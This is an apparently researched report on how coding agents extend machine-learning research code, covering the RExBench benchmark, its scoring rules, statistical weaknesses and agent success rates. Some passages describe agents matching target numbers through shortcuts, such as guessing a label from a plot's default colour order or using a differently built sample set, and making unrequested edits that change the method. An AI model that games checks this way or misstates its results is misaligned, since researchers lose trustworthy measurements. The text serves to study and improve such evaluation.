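# Coding agents that add experiments to existing machine learning codebases

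## What does it mean for an agent to extend a research codebase?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and, if allowed, runs commands in a loop until it finishes a task. Machine learning researchers increasingly give such an agent a working project and ask for one more experiment, such as running the same test on a different model or repeating a training run with one component switched off. A repository is the full set of code, configuration and data files behind a project, and an extension is a new experiment or modification that someone adds to a repository that already runs. Much of this work is ordinary programming, but the end product is a measurement, which can be wrong even when the code runs without errors.

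### What a research repository contains

Most machine learning results come from a series of programs. Data preparation scripts download or generate examples, clean them, and split them into training and test sets. Model code defines a neural network or loads one that somebody else trained. Training code adjusts the network's internal numbers to fit the training examples, and evaluation code runs the trained network on the test examples and computes a metric such as accuracy. Configuration files hold settings that these programs share, such as the dataset, the number of training steps, and where to save the output. Some projects omit stages, such as those that only query existing models and train nothing.

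Each step in the chain depends on the earlier ones, so a change near the start can alter the final result. Suppose an edit to the data preparation script drops every sentence longer than fifty words. Training and evaluation would still run as before, but the reported accuracy would be for a different experiment.

A newcomer to a repository needs some guide to all this. McGill University hosts a checklist of what shared research code should include: the software it depends on, training code, evaluation code, trained models, and a README (an introductory text file) with the exact command behind each reported result. Published code often falls well short of this. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) searched 1,008 public repositories linked from papers at ICML 2024, a major machine learning conference.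 About 95% had a README, but a combined 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list the required software, and few had automated tests. These figures are rough because the search covered the repositories as they stood in 2025, and some projects list their requirements elsewhere. The shortage of tests matters here because a good test suite detects when new code breaks an old feature, and most research repositories have no such check.

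The agent therefore has to work out for itself which code corresponds to which sentence of the paper. *AblateCell* (2026), an agent for repositories of biological cell models, treats this as a separate task. It prompts the language model to match each component in the paper to specific modules, configuration files, start-up commands and training or evaluation scripts, and to flag any gaps between paper and code.

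### The agent, its framework and its patch

A language model only produces text. The agent framework is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop to work in, and frameworks differ a great deal in what they let a model do. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee et al., 2025), a benchmark of 12 extensions to published AI research, tested the same models in two frameworks. Its version of aider showed the model a list of the repository's files, had it choose which to change, and then took all its edits in one turn. OpenHands let the model search the files, read the paper, run shell commands, edit, and look again, for up to 250 steps. With Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands averaged about 99 turns per task, while aider always used two.

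Edwards and colleagues switched off Python execution in both frameworks, so no agent could test the experiment it had just written. This is a handicap that a researcher would have no reason to impose in ordinary work.

The framework outputs the agent's work as a patch, a file listing every line that the agent added, removed or changed. Anyone can apply the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and run the result. A submission to RExBench consists of one patch for each task, plus a log of what the agent did.

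The patch is judged against a baseline, which is the result of the unmodified method. *FML-bench* (2025), another benchmark for research agents, instructs the agent to record a snapshot of the original code and read the original results before editing anything. Every later modification counts as a change from that snapshot. Some files are off limits, and if a change seems to require editing one of them, the agent must find another way to make it, such as a wrapper or a new configuration option.

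Two runs of identical code can end with different accuracies, because a network usually starts training from random numbers and, as Wolter and Veeramacheneni point out, training isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution from any given start. The random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that a run can be repeated. If the baseline and the modified version each ran once, on different seeds, a small gap in accuracy between them might be luck.

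Each RExBench task also has a reference implementation, an expert-written solution. To produce it, a researcher at PhD-student level or above checked that the original code reproduced the paper's results, wrote the extension, and recorded the numbers it gave. At least one other RExBench author then validated the work. Agents never see this solution, and the benchmark scores them by whether their numbers match the recorded ones.

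### Three requests that look alike

"Here is a repository, do some research with it" can mean quite different things.

A researcher may ask the agent to implement a specified change. The researcher has already decided what to vary and how to test it, and the agent works out where to change the code. RExBench consists of requests like this. One task is to retrain a model without early stopping (halting training once performance on held-out examples stops improving). Another is to repeat a set of reasoning tests on an openly available model. The researcher may have a hunch about the outcome, but the goal isn't to improve a score, so if the change lowers accuracy, lower accuracy is the correct result.

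A researcher may also give the agent working starter code and ask for a better score. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) contains 48 such tasks. In each, the agent has to improve on a published baseline in an imperfect open-source repository. The agent chooses the method, and it is clear whether a higher or lower score is better.

In a replication task, an agent reproduces a published result. PaperBench, for example, has agents replicate 20 conference papers. Having a published result makes the agent's work easier to check, but the model may have seen a solution during training. Edwards and colleagues chose extensions partly to avoid this problem because, as far as they know, nobody has published solutions to their extension tasks.

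*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) makes similar distinctions in its survey of earlier work. It lists RExBench under expert-written extensions and describes scores on two other benchmarks, MLGym and MLRC-Bench, as improvement over a provided baseline. This report covers specified extensions and improvements to starter code, and includes replication only as a contrast. In both kinds of task it covers, the agent starts with code that runs and must change the method without changing how it is evaluated.

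Real requests don't fit neatly into these categories. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, built 75 tasks from researchers' own sessions with agents and found researchers asking for single steps in the middle of a project, such as fixing a crashed script or adding one more table to a draft. A researcher who asks for a repair may not mention the method but still expects the agent to leave it unchanged.

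### Why an extension is a controlled comparison

Suppose a published method scores 80% and the modified version scores 76%. As in any controlled experiment, the researcher can attribute the four-point drop to the modification only if everything else stayed the same. If the agent also reworded the prompt or processed the data slightly differently, the researcher cannot tell from the scores whether the modification or the other change caused the drop.

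Code edits can change an experiment in many ways that are easy to miss. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) gives rules for identifying the research decisions in a repository's history. Formatting, bug fixes and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) count as routine unless there is evidence that they alter the scientific method or its evaluation. That exception is important because an edit that looks routine may be an unintended research decision.

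Lin and colleagues, for example, asked agents to repair the training of a model called CylindFormer. Two attempts got the model updating its parameters again as it should, so both worked by the usual programmer's standard. One passed all 20 items on the checklist. The other passed 16 because it had changed how the code handled coordinates, labelled overlaps and computed part of the training objective. The reference paper had specified all three, so this repair no longer trained the model that the paper described.

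Some changes require others, so an extension can't always vary only the thing under study. For example, a different language model may need a different prompt format, and someone then has to decide whether the format is part of the change. Edwards and colleagues wrote constraints into their instructions wherever they foresaw such choices, even naming the software library that should compute a correlation. A researcher typing a quick request to an agent will rarely specify this much.

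### A worked case: the WinoDict extension

One RExBench task, for example, builds on *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether a language model can learn a new word from a definition in its prompt. *WinoDict* starts from Winograd sentences, in which the reader has to decide what a pronoun refers to and changing one word flips the answer. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. *WinoDict* replaces the deciding word with an invented one and supplies a definition, so a model that cannot use the definition can only guess. Here, "feared" becomes "plested", and to plest is defined as to be scared of something or want to avoid it.

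The model does not write out an answer. The evaluation code puts each candidate in the pronoun's place and compares how probable the model finds the text that follows:

score = ln P(*y* : *d* | *x* : *o*₁) − ln P(*y* : *d* | *x* : *o*₂)

Here *x* is the text before the pronoun, *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the two candidates, *y* is the rest of the sentence, *d* is the definition, and the colon joins pieces of text. The first candidate is chosen if the score is positive, and the second if it is negative. On the 180 puzzles from the original Winograd collection, Google's PaLM 540B, with five solved examples in its prompt, got 78.6% right with invented words and 95.6% with ordinary words.

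The extension replaces the invented words with existing English words that take on a new meaning in the puzzle, so a model would have to suppress what it already knows about each word. Edwards and colleagues hypothesised that this is harder than learning a new word, and that the difficulty may depend on how common the borrowed word is. Eisenschlos and colleagues had already tried existing words with new meanings and seen PaLM drop to 75.6%, so the new part of the extension is grouping the words by frequency.

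Before writing anything, the agent has to find the code that swaps words into the puzzles and the grammatical information that specifies each word's form. It also has to find the evaluation code, including the "last_def" template, which puts the definition after the sentence. Finally, it needs the four word lists in the "words" directory, the list of installed software, and the stored copy of Gemma 2 9B, the model to test, which is outside the repository at a path given in the instruction.

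Then it has to add the following:

1. Candidate lists for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, built from the four files, which rank words by their frequency in the British National Corpus. The "top" group takes the most frequent 20% of words, except for adjectives, where it takes 35%. The "bottom" group takes the same shares from the rare end, and the "all" group has no filter.
2. A sampling step that gives each puzzle a replacement with the same part of speech as the original word.
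3. An inflection step, using the language-processing libraries spaCy and lemminflect. "Feared" is in the past tense, so if the sampled verb is "carry", the sentence needs "carried".
4. New datasets, saved in the "data" directory, and a run of Gemma on the Winograd puzzles for each frequency group, with five solved examples in the prompt.
5. A single script, run_final.sh, that does all of this from start to finish without further input.

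An agent could easily miss the exception for adjectives. Adjectives account for 74 of the 180 puzzles, and an agent that used 20% throughout would draw the adjective replacements from the wrong pool. The script would still run, and the output would look normal.

The instruction tells the agent to keep all other aspects of the repository unchanged, which covers the puzzles, the definitions, the scoring formula and the wording that introduces each definition ("The verb to … means to …" for verbs, "The word … refers to …" for nouns). In the original study, switching from invented to existing words lowered PaLM's score by 3 percentage points, or about five puzzles out of 180. Moving the definition from after the sentence to before it lowered the score on the invented words by 6.4 points, and giving the model one solved example instead of five lowered the score by 3.2 points. An agent that accidentally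 changed the definition's position or the number of examples could therefore create an effect as large as the one it was supposed to measure.

The run must write three files to the "results" directory, one for each frequency group: res_top.json, res_bottom.json and res_all.json. The expert's version takes about half an hour on a single A100 GPU. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, matched the numbers from the expert's version in three of five attempts.

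Those three files are enough to compare common words with rare ones, but they can't show whether existing words are harder than invented ones, because none of them contains a result for invented words. The 78.6% from the original study can't be used for that comparison because it is PaLM's result, and the extension uses Gemma. A researcher would also have to run the invented-word puzzles on Gemma under the same settings. The task does not ask for that baseline, so an agent could follow the instruction exactly and leave half of the hypothesis untested.

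## How can a benchmark score an experiment that nobody has published?

A replication can be checked against the published paper, but an extension has no known result until somebody runs the experiment. Edwards and colleagues therefore ran all 12 RExBench extensions themselves, kept the results private, and scored agents on whether their code produced the same numbers. This works only if correct programs reliably produce those numbers and incorrect ones don't, and there are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

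### Choosing and building the tasks

The benchmark uses papers from fields that its team knew, with released code that still worked. When an expert reran the original code, the trends that mattered for the extension had to reappear. The expert's own solution to the extension also had to give repeatable results. This counted against extensions that needed a closed commercial model, because the company might withdraw the model. Each reference run had to take less than 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

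The resulting tasks change different parts of a research project:

| Task | What changes | Extension | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Model | Retrain without early stopping | 5 hours |
| Entity Tracking | Model | Test a model that also handles images | 2 hours |
| Instruction Tuning | Model | Run the rule-based experiment on OLMo-7B | 5 hours |
| Reasoning or Reciting | Model | Repeat the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6 hours |
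| VariErr-NLI | Model, data | Train a compact model to categorise annotations | 10 minutes |
| Mission Impossible | Data, evaluation | Compare learning on English and on English altered by rules that no known language has | 4 hours |
| Othello | Data, evaluation | Describe the board as current player and opponent, not white and black | 1 hour |
| WinoDict | Data, evaluation | Give existing words new meanings | 30 minutes |
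| Explain then Translate | Algorithm | Measure how complex each programming problem is | Under 1 minute |
| Re-reading | Algorithm | Try the prompting strategy on multi-step arithmetic | 30 minutes |
| Tree of Thoughts | Algorithm | Investigate how the search method fails on DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 20 minutes |
| CheckEval | Evaluation | Learn how much weight each question on an AI judge's checklist should carry | 1 minute |

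The categories are loose. Re-reading, for instance, counts as a change of algorithm, although the extension tests an existing prompting strategy on a new combination of model and dataset. The tasks also differ in size. The expert's solution raises cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) by 1 in Entity Tracking and by 93 in CheckEval, although CheckEval takes a minute to run.

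The expert also wrote the instruction for each task, and several authors revised it. The instruction describes the experiment at a high level and leaves the agent to find the relevant code. It includes details missing from the paper and repository, such as exact model names and training settings, so the agent needs no outside information.

Edwards and colleagues keep the solutions in private repositories on Bitbucket. They avoided GitHub because developers have trained language models on GitHub data and may have included some private repositories. This protects the existing solutions, but the team presented the benchmark at a conference in July 2026, and a reader could implement one of the extensions and post the code.

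Two tasks, the COGS and Othello extensions, take their ideas from follow-up papers, so only their code was unpublished from the start. A model's training data may therefore have included the results but not the code changes made in these repositories. OpenHands passed both tasks in at least four of five attempts with Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, all 2025 models. But both tasks also need fairly small edits, so the scores don't establish whether prior knowledge helped.

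### Running and scoring a patch

To score a patch, the evaluation server loads the original repository and its packages into a container, an isolated software environment identical for every submission to that task. It applies the patch and runs the code, stopping it if it is still running after 12 hours. The slowest reference solution takes about six hours, so an agent's program can be fairly inefficient and still finish. When the program ends or crashes, the server collects its result files and logs.

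Edwards and colleagues compute three metrics from all this. Execution success is the share of attempts in which the code runs without errors. Final success, the main metric, is the share in which the results match those of the reference implementation. File recall measures whether the agent edited the same files as the expert:

file recall = |*A* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|

Here *A* is the set of files the agent edited and *E* is the set the expert edited. If the expert edited four files, and the agent edited three of those plus six others, file recall is 3/4. The six extra files don't lower the score, so the metric can't detect over-editing, which means making unrequested changes.

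File recall, the share of the expert's edited files that the agent also edited, can be zero for a perfect solution. An agent could copy the relevant code into new files, make the right changes there, and point the rest of the repository to the copies. On the Instruction Tuning task, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet matched the reference results in two of five attempts with a file recall of 0.00. On VariErr-NLI, the same agent edited every file that the expert had edited in all five attempts, but its code crashed every time. File recall helps somewhat to diagnose where an agent looked, but it is a poor guide to whether the experiment works.

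The other two metrics, execution success and final success, are not always consistent. OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus has a published final success rate of 60% on Instruction Tuning but an execution success rate of 0%, even though a program has to run before it can produce correct results. The program may have written its results and then crashed, since the server collects result files even after a crash. The discrepancy affects three of 60 attempts, enough to change the agent's overall success rate by five percentage points.

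### How close is close enough?

RExBench requires an exact match for experiments that give the same numbers every time. For the rest, Edwards and colleagues ran the reference implementation five times with different random seeds, and they accept any result within two standard deviations of the mean.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five runs gave accuracies of 61.2%, 61.5%, 60.9%, 61.4% and 61.0%. The mean is 61.2%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.26, and dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 0.065 and a sample standard deviation of about 0.25. The accepted range is about 60.7% to 61.7%, so an agent that gets 61.6% passes and one that gets 61.9% fails.

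Two standard deviations sounds like a 95% range. It would be one, roughly, if the true mean and spread were known and the results followed a normal distribution. But both come from only five runs. The mean of five runs has an error of its own, with a fifth of the variance of a single run, so the gap between a new run and that mean has 1.2 times the variance of a single run. The estimated standard deviation is shakier still. To allow for both problems, divide the gap by its estimated size:

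*T* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* × √1.2)

Let *T* = (*x* − *m*)/(*s*√1.2), where *x* is the new result, *m* is the mean of the five reference runs and *s* is their sample standard deviation. A University of Maryland lecture, *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005), uses the theorem that this ratio follows a t distribution. With five runs, that distribution has four degrees of freedom and much fatter tails than the normal curve. The RExBench rule rejects a result when *x* is more than 2*s* from *m*, which is the same as *T* being beyond ±2/√1.2, or about ±1.83. If seeds were independent, a correct program would fail about 14% of the time.

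A true 95% range has to be wider. For five runs, the formula in *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a page from the statistics manual of NIST, the US standards institute, gives 3.04 sample standard deviations on either side of the mean. In the example, that widens the accepted range to about 60.4 to 62.0. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents reproduce published results from the original code, did use a 95% prediction interval. It had only three reference runs, so the same formula gives almost five sample standard deviations on either side. A wider range rejects fewer correct programs but accepts more wrong ones.

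The 14% is also an average over all possible sets of five runs, but a benchmark draws one set per task and uses it for every agent. If the true standard deviation in the example were 0.4 and the five runs happened to fall close together, a correct program would miss the range about 20% of the time, even if their mean were exactly right. Testing more agents wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be scored against the same narrow range.

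This applies to RExBench only to the extent that an agent's run is a fresh random draw. Edwards and colleagues fix the random seeds in each repository wherever possible and run agents' code on the same hardware as the reference solution. If the agent's program uses random numbers in exactly the same way as the expert's, it should reproduce the expert's result for that seed. If that seed was one of the five, the agent is certain to pass, because none of five numbers can be more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from their mean.

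Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that two programs will get the same result. A program that shuffles its data before sampling uses the random numbers in a different order from one that samples first, so their results can differ. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an audit of CORE-Bench, describes a script that set its seed at the start and later computed a p-value from random resamples of the data. An agent that ran only the later calculation never set the seed, so it got different samples.

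Edwards and colleagues report no false positives (wrong programs inside the range) and no false negatives (correct programs outside it), which is decent evidence that the real error rate is well below 14%. They checked their two top agents, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet and with GPT-5, most closely for silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. Those agents had 36 successful attempts between them. If each had been an independent draw against a five-run range, about six more correct attempts should have fallen outside it. Exact-match tasks and fixed seeds may well explain why Edwards and colleagues found none.

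Relying on that for stronger agents would be rash, though. Even the experts who wrote the solutions couldn't always trace why a program had given the wrong result, so a correct program that missed the expected result by chance might have looked like another unexplained failure. On CORE-Bench, for example, the best agent that Siegel and colleagues tested in 2024 solved 21% of the tasks at the hardest level. By 2026 agents were solving nearly all of them, and Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven were grading errors, such as ranges that excluded a correct answer because of rounding. In another task, three runs had agreed when the benchmark was built, but two later runs showed that the answer varied. Earlier agents had mostly failed before they got far enough to expose such problems.

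### Can a wrong program give the right number?

An agent can match a published result without running the same experiment. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that had to reproduce a neural network's accuracy at predicting which phases form in metal alloys. The published accuracy was about 0.89, measured only on test samples at temperatures between 1250 and 1450. The agent matched it almost exactly, but on a differently constructed set of samples, so a grader who compared only the two accuracies would have missed the difference.

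RExBench is better protected against shortcuts than a replication test. In a replication, the agent may know the target figure from the paper and stop once it gets there. A RExBench agent never sees the target, and the repository can't contain it because the experiment has never been run. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 CORE-Bench tasks in which an agent could get the right answer without reproducing the result. In one, it could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting library's default order of colours. An agent can't take that kind of shortcut in RExBench.

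A wrong program could still pass by coincidence. If the accuracies of wrong programs were spread evenly over 20 points, about one in 20 would fall within an accepted range one point wide. A coincidental pass is much less likely when a task checks several numbers or requires an exact match.

But many wrong programs contain one small mistake and otherwise do what the expert's program does, so their results cluster around the right answer. In the invented example, a mistake that shifts accuracy by less than about half a point will usually go unnoticed. That may be tolerable for a researcher who only wants the accuracy figure, but it's a bigger problem if someone later builds on the code and the mistake has a larger effect on other data.

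The method would be weakest where the extension makes no difference to the results. Edwards and colleagues describe agents whose edits had no practical effect, so the program returned the original paper's results. These agents failed because the reference results were different. If the extension had truly made no difference, an agent that changed nothing would have passed. Null results are common in research and often worth knowing, but designers of a benchmark that scores by matching numbers have good reason to avoid them, or at least to check that the new code ran.

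Reading the code instead of checking its output also has a drawback, because a reviewer could easily miss a single missing symbol that a numerical check would expose at once. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, includes a program that had the right overall structure but left out a factor of *i*, the imaginary unit, in one term, and every value in the computed array came out undefined. Across the benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 43% for its code but only 21% for the accuracy of its data.

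Matching numbers can also be unfair to a correct program for a reason unrelated to seeds. Five runs of the expert's program show how much that program varies, but another programmer could follow the same instruction faithfully and write one with a slightly different average. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on 31 tabular classification tasks. Programs selected for high scores beat fresh programs written from the same specification by an average of 0.38 or 0.45 points on an accuracy scale, depending on how the agents worked. A gap of that size would use up most of the half-point margin in the example. The evidence is thin, however. Both uncertainty intervals reach almost to zero, and in an analysis that accounted for whether programs followed the specification, removing a single task nearly eliminated one of the gaps.

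A match in RExBench is good evidence that the agent ran the intended experiment, if the extension has a clear effect. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it may come from a serious mistake or from a reasonable choice that the instruction didn't rule out. Edwards and colleagues suggest checking intermediate steps, which would help tell the two apart, but such checks take a lot of manual work and don't suit every task.

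### Clearer instructions than real research offers

RExBench instead leaves the agent few choices that could affect the result, which makes the scoring fairer but the task less realistic. Edwards and colleagues admit that their instructions are much clearer than those a researcher would normally get, even when someone else supplies the idea. Their example is an adviser who asks a PhD student, "How about we try X this time?" The student then has to work out, often by trial and error, which data, settings and measure would test X fairly. Two good students might settle on different experiments and get different numbers, and a benchmark with one reference answer would have to fail at least one of them.

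RExBench's instructions make its tasks easier than ordinary research, but the agents in the original tests couldn't run Python or ask anyone a question, which made the tasks harder. The scores therefore aren't necessarily an upper limit on what agents can do in practice.

The controlled conditions are unusual too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Without those, someone who gets a different number can't easily tell whether the cause is an error in the code or randomness.

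Edwards and colleagues consider a good score necessary but not sufficient for trusting an agent with research code. Their 12 tasks are mostly about language models, and an expert worked out the answer to each in advance. A researcher who asks for a new experiment has no such answer to compare with.

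## How often do agents implement a specified extension correctly?

The best agent with a published RExBench score, OpenHands with Claude 4.5 Opus, matched the reference results in 25 of 60 attempts (42%). This rate is a poor estimate of what a researcher would see today, because no agent in the test could run Python and no model newer than Claude 4.5 Opus, which dates from November 2025, has a published score. The detailed results are more useful because they show where the agents got stuck.

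### Scores on the 12 extensions

Edwards and colleagues ran each agent five times on each task. These are the results without hints for their four strongest models, from the April 2026 version of the paper:

| Model | Release | Framework | Final success | Execution success | File recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | November 2025 | OpenHands | 42% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | November 2025 | aider | 23% | 47% | 0.79 |
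| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenHands | 27% | 62% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | aider | 2% | 42% | 0.71 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | OpenHands | 33% | 68% | 0.76 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | aider | 13% | 52% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | OpenHands | 27% | 45% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | aider | 8% | 23% | 0.81 |

The paper's appendix lists a 19% success rate for aider with Claude 4 Sonnet, but the results for the individual tasks add up to eight successes in 60 attempts, or 13%.

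The weaker models rarely succeeded. OpenAI's o4-mini had a success rate of 8% in OpenHands and 3% in aider, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 failed every attempt in both. DeepSeek-R1 often reasoned at great length and then wrote no code. In aider, 111 of its 180 attempts, including those with hints, ended with an empty patch.

The framework mattered far more than finding the right files. Every model in the table did 18 to 25 percentage points better in OpenHands than in aider, which gave the model only one turn for all its edits. In aider, o1 edited 77% of the files that the expert had edited, a larger share than Claude 4.5 Opus did in OpenHands, but it never got a correct result.

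### More detailed hints did not always help

To find out what was limiting the agents, Edwards and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of hint. Location hints point to hard-to-find information, for example by naming a function to edit, mentioning that the README explains a setting, or supplying the ID number of a special token. Step-by-step hints break the expert's solution into implementation steps, and agents that got them also got the location hints.

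Final success in OpenHands changed as follows:

| Model | No hints | Location hints | Step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |

According to the paper's abstract, the best score with hints is below 44%. That was true of the original 12 agents, but Claude 4.5 Opus, which the team tested later, scored well above 44%.

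Location hints added 10 to 20 points for all four models. Once told where to look, these agents could evidently write the code for many of the extensions they had failed. The hints helped aider less, and its score with Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 23% to 13%. Its file recall also fell, from 0.79 to 0.56, so it may have produced more empty patches in that round.

Edwards and colleagues expected agents to do better still with a list of the expert's steps, and sometimes they did. On the Explain then Translate extension, aider with Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 made 15 attempts without hints, all of which ran but gave wrong results. With step-by-step hints, 13 of 15 attempts were correct.

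On the Othello extension, by contrast, step-by-step hints made Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform worse. In OpenHands, it succeeded in all five attempts without hints and all five with location hints, but failed all five with step-by-step hints, although its code still ran every time. The step-by-step hint named an existing helper function, which the model couldn't use properly. Without that hint, it had written the function's logic correctly from scratch. Claude 4 Sonnet passed all five attempts with the same hint. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the hint wasn't misleading, and that models differ in which of several good solutions they can implement.

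That explanation fits less well on Entity Tracking. Across all 14 combinations of model and framework, 37 of 70 attempts succeeded with location hints, but only 14 of 70 with step-by-step hints. Claude 4.5 Opus in OpenHands went from five successes in five attempts to none, and this task accounts for most of its overall drop from 62% to 50%. Because so many agents did worse with the same step-by-step hints, the hints themselves are the more likely cause. They were possible to follow, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands passed all five attempts with them.

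### A few tasks account for most of the successes

An average of 42% could mean that an agent has a moderate chance on every task. In fact, some tasks were almost certain successes and others almost certain failures. This table pools the four OpenHands agents above, so each entry is out of 20 attempts:

| Task | No hints | Location hints | Step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 20 | 16 | 14 |
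| COGS | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Explain then Translate | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Instruction Tuning | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| WinoDict | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Mission Impossible | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Re-reading | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Entity Tracking | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| CheckEval | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning or Reciting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VariErr-NLI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without hints, agents succeeded 77 times, and 52 of those successes came from three tasks. A researcher would have found the agents excellent for a request like the Othello extension but useless for one like CheckEval.

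The Entity Tracking results are the oddest in the table. Without hints, all 20 attempts by the stronger agents crashed, although the agents had edited every file that the expert edited. With location hints, 16 of 20 attempts succeeded. Aider with Claude 4.5 Opus did worse overall but solved this task in all five attempts without hints. The extension needs only a small edit, so the stronger agents probably all failed on the same detail.

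No agent solved either of two tasks, "Reasoning or Reciting" and "VariErr-NLI", in 210 attempts at each (14 agents, three hint settings and five attempts per setting). The hints were partly meant to check that the tasks were possible, but no attempt confirmed this for these two.

Agents failed at the two tasks in different ways. On VariErr-NLI, most programs crashed. Claude 4.5 Opus in OpenHands got only one of its 15 programs to run, even though it had again edited all the right files. An agent that could read the error messages might have fixed the crashes, so this task may be easier than it looks.

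The results for Reasoning or Reciting are harder to explain. Given step-by-step hints, OpenHands produced 15 programs using Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. All 15 ran to the end but gave results outside the accepted range. The agents left 60% of the files that the expert edited untouched, so they may have skipped part of the work. Alternatively, the instruction may not specify a choice that the expert made. The reference result could also be wrong, as some in CORE-Bench were.

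A second expert could help determine whether the two tasks are solvable as written by attempting them from the instructions alone. If neither is, dropping both would raise Claude 4.5 Opus's score from 42% to 50%, a noticeable change but not enough to alter the overall conclusion.

### What makes an extension hard?

Edwards and colleagues looked for an answer in four features of the tasks: how many lines the expert's solution changed, how many files the repository has, how popular it is on GitHub, and how often other papers cite the original work. Popularity and citations stand in for how familiar a model might be with the code and the topic. They fitted all four together:

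final success ~ lines changed + file count + popularity + citations + (1 | model)

The last term gives each model its own baseline, which separates differences between models from differences between tasks. Tasks with more changed lines had lower success rates (a coefficient of −0.038, p < 0.01). Popularity had a statistically significant but negligible effect, and the other two features had no significant effect. Edwards and colleagues consider the size of the edit the most important factor in failure.

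That is plausible, but the regression is weaker evidence for it than the p-value suggests. All four features describe the task, so each has only 12 different values, however many attempts the agents make. The formula has a term for the model but none for the task, so it counts five failures on CheckEval as five separate pieces of evidence about long edits, even though they may all share a cause that may have nothing to do with length. Fitting an intercept and four slopes to 12 tasks would leave only seven degrees of freedom.

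Tasks that add more complexity weren't consistently harder for the agents either. Cyclomatic complexity correlates strongly with the number of changed lines (0.845), so the team left it out of the regression. Entity Tracking and Re-reading add the least complexity, yet the four OpenHands agents succeeded in only 1 of 40 attempts at them without hints. The same agents succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts at WinoDict and Instruction Tuning, which add far more. Across all 12 tasks, the rank correlation between added complexity and successes without hints is only about −0.2. With so few tasks, it would have to reach nearly −0.6 to be significant at the 5% level.

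CheckEval adds more than three times as much complexity as any other task, and no agent solved it without hints. One such outlier can change the slope of a regression line by itself. The safest reading is that large edits probably make failure more likely, but small edits don't guarantee success.

### How much does the same agent vary?

Agents make random choices as they write, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. RExBench's task results give an idea of how much this matters. If an agent solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the attempts are independent, the number of tasks it solves in one pass through the benchmark has variance

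Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved four tasks in 40% or 60% of its attempts, and each adds 0.24 to the variance in the number of tasks solved per pass. The other tasks, which it always or never solved, add nothing. The total variance is 0.96, so the standard deviation is about one task, or 8 percentage points. Averaging five passes reduces this to just under 4 points.

Real single passes vary about as much. Edwards and colleagues' leaderboard, as archived in March 2026, lists three passes by OpenHands with an unspecified Claude model, which scored 17%, 25% and 33%. Aider with Claude scored 8%, 8% and 25%. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent framework, scored 25% on all three passes. Comparing only aider's best pass with OpenHands' worst would rank aider higher, even though OpenHands scored higher on average.

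The choice of tasks adds a bigger uncertainty. If the 12 extensions were a random sample of all the extensions a researcher might request, the 95% interval around Claude 4 Sonnet's 33% would run from roughly 8% to 58%. They aren't a random sample, so even that interval understates the uncertainty. Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of the noise, but Claude 4.5 Opus's 8-point lead over Claude 4 Sonnet still has a standard error of about 6 points. Three of Opus's five extra successes come from Tree of Thoughts, and three of its passes are on Instruction Tuning, where its published execution success is zero. The benchmark can distinguish GPT-5 from o1, but not agents whose scores are much closer than theirs.

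Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) made a far more thorough measurement in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. In September 2026, they gave agents working code for predicting flight delays to improve. They scored the results by AUC, the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran six pairings of an agent framework with an open-weight model 52 times each, with the same data, prompt and computing budget.

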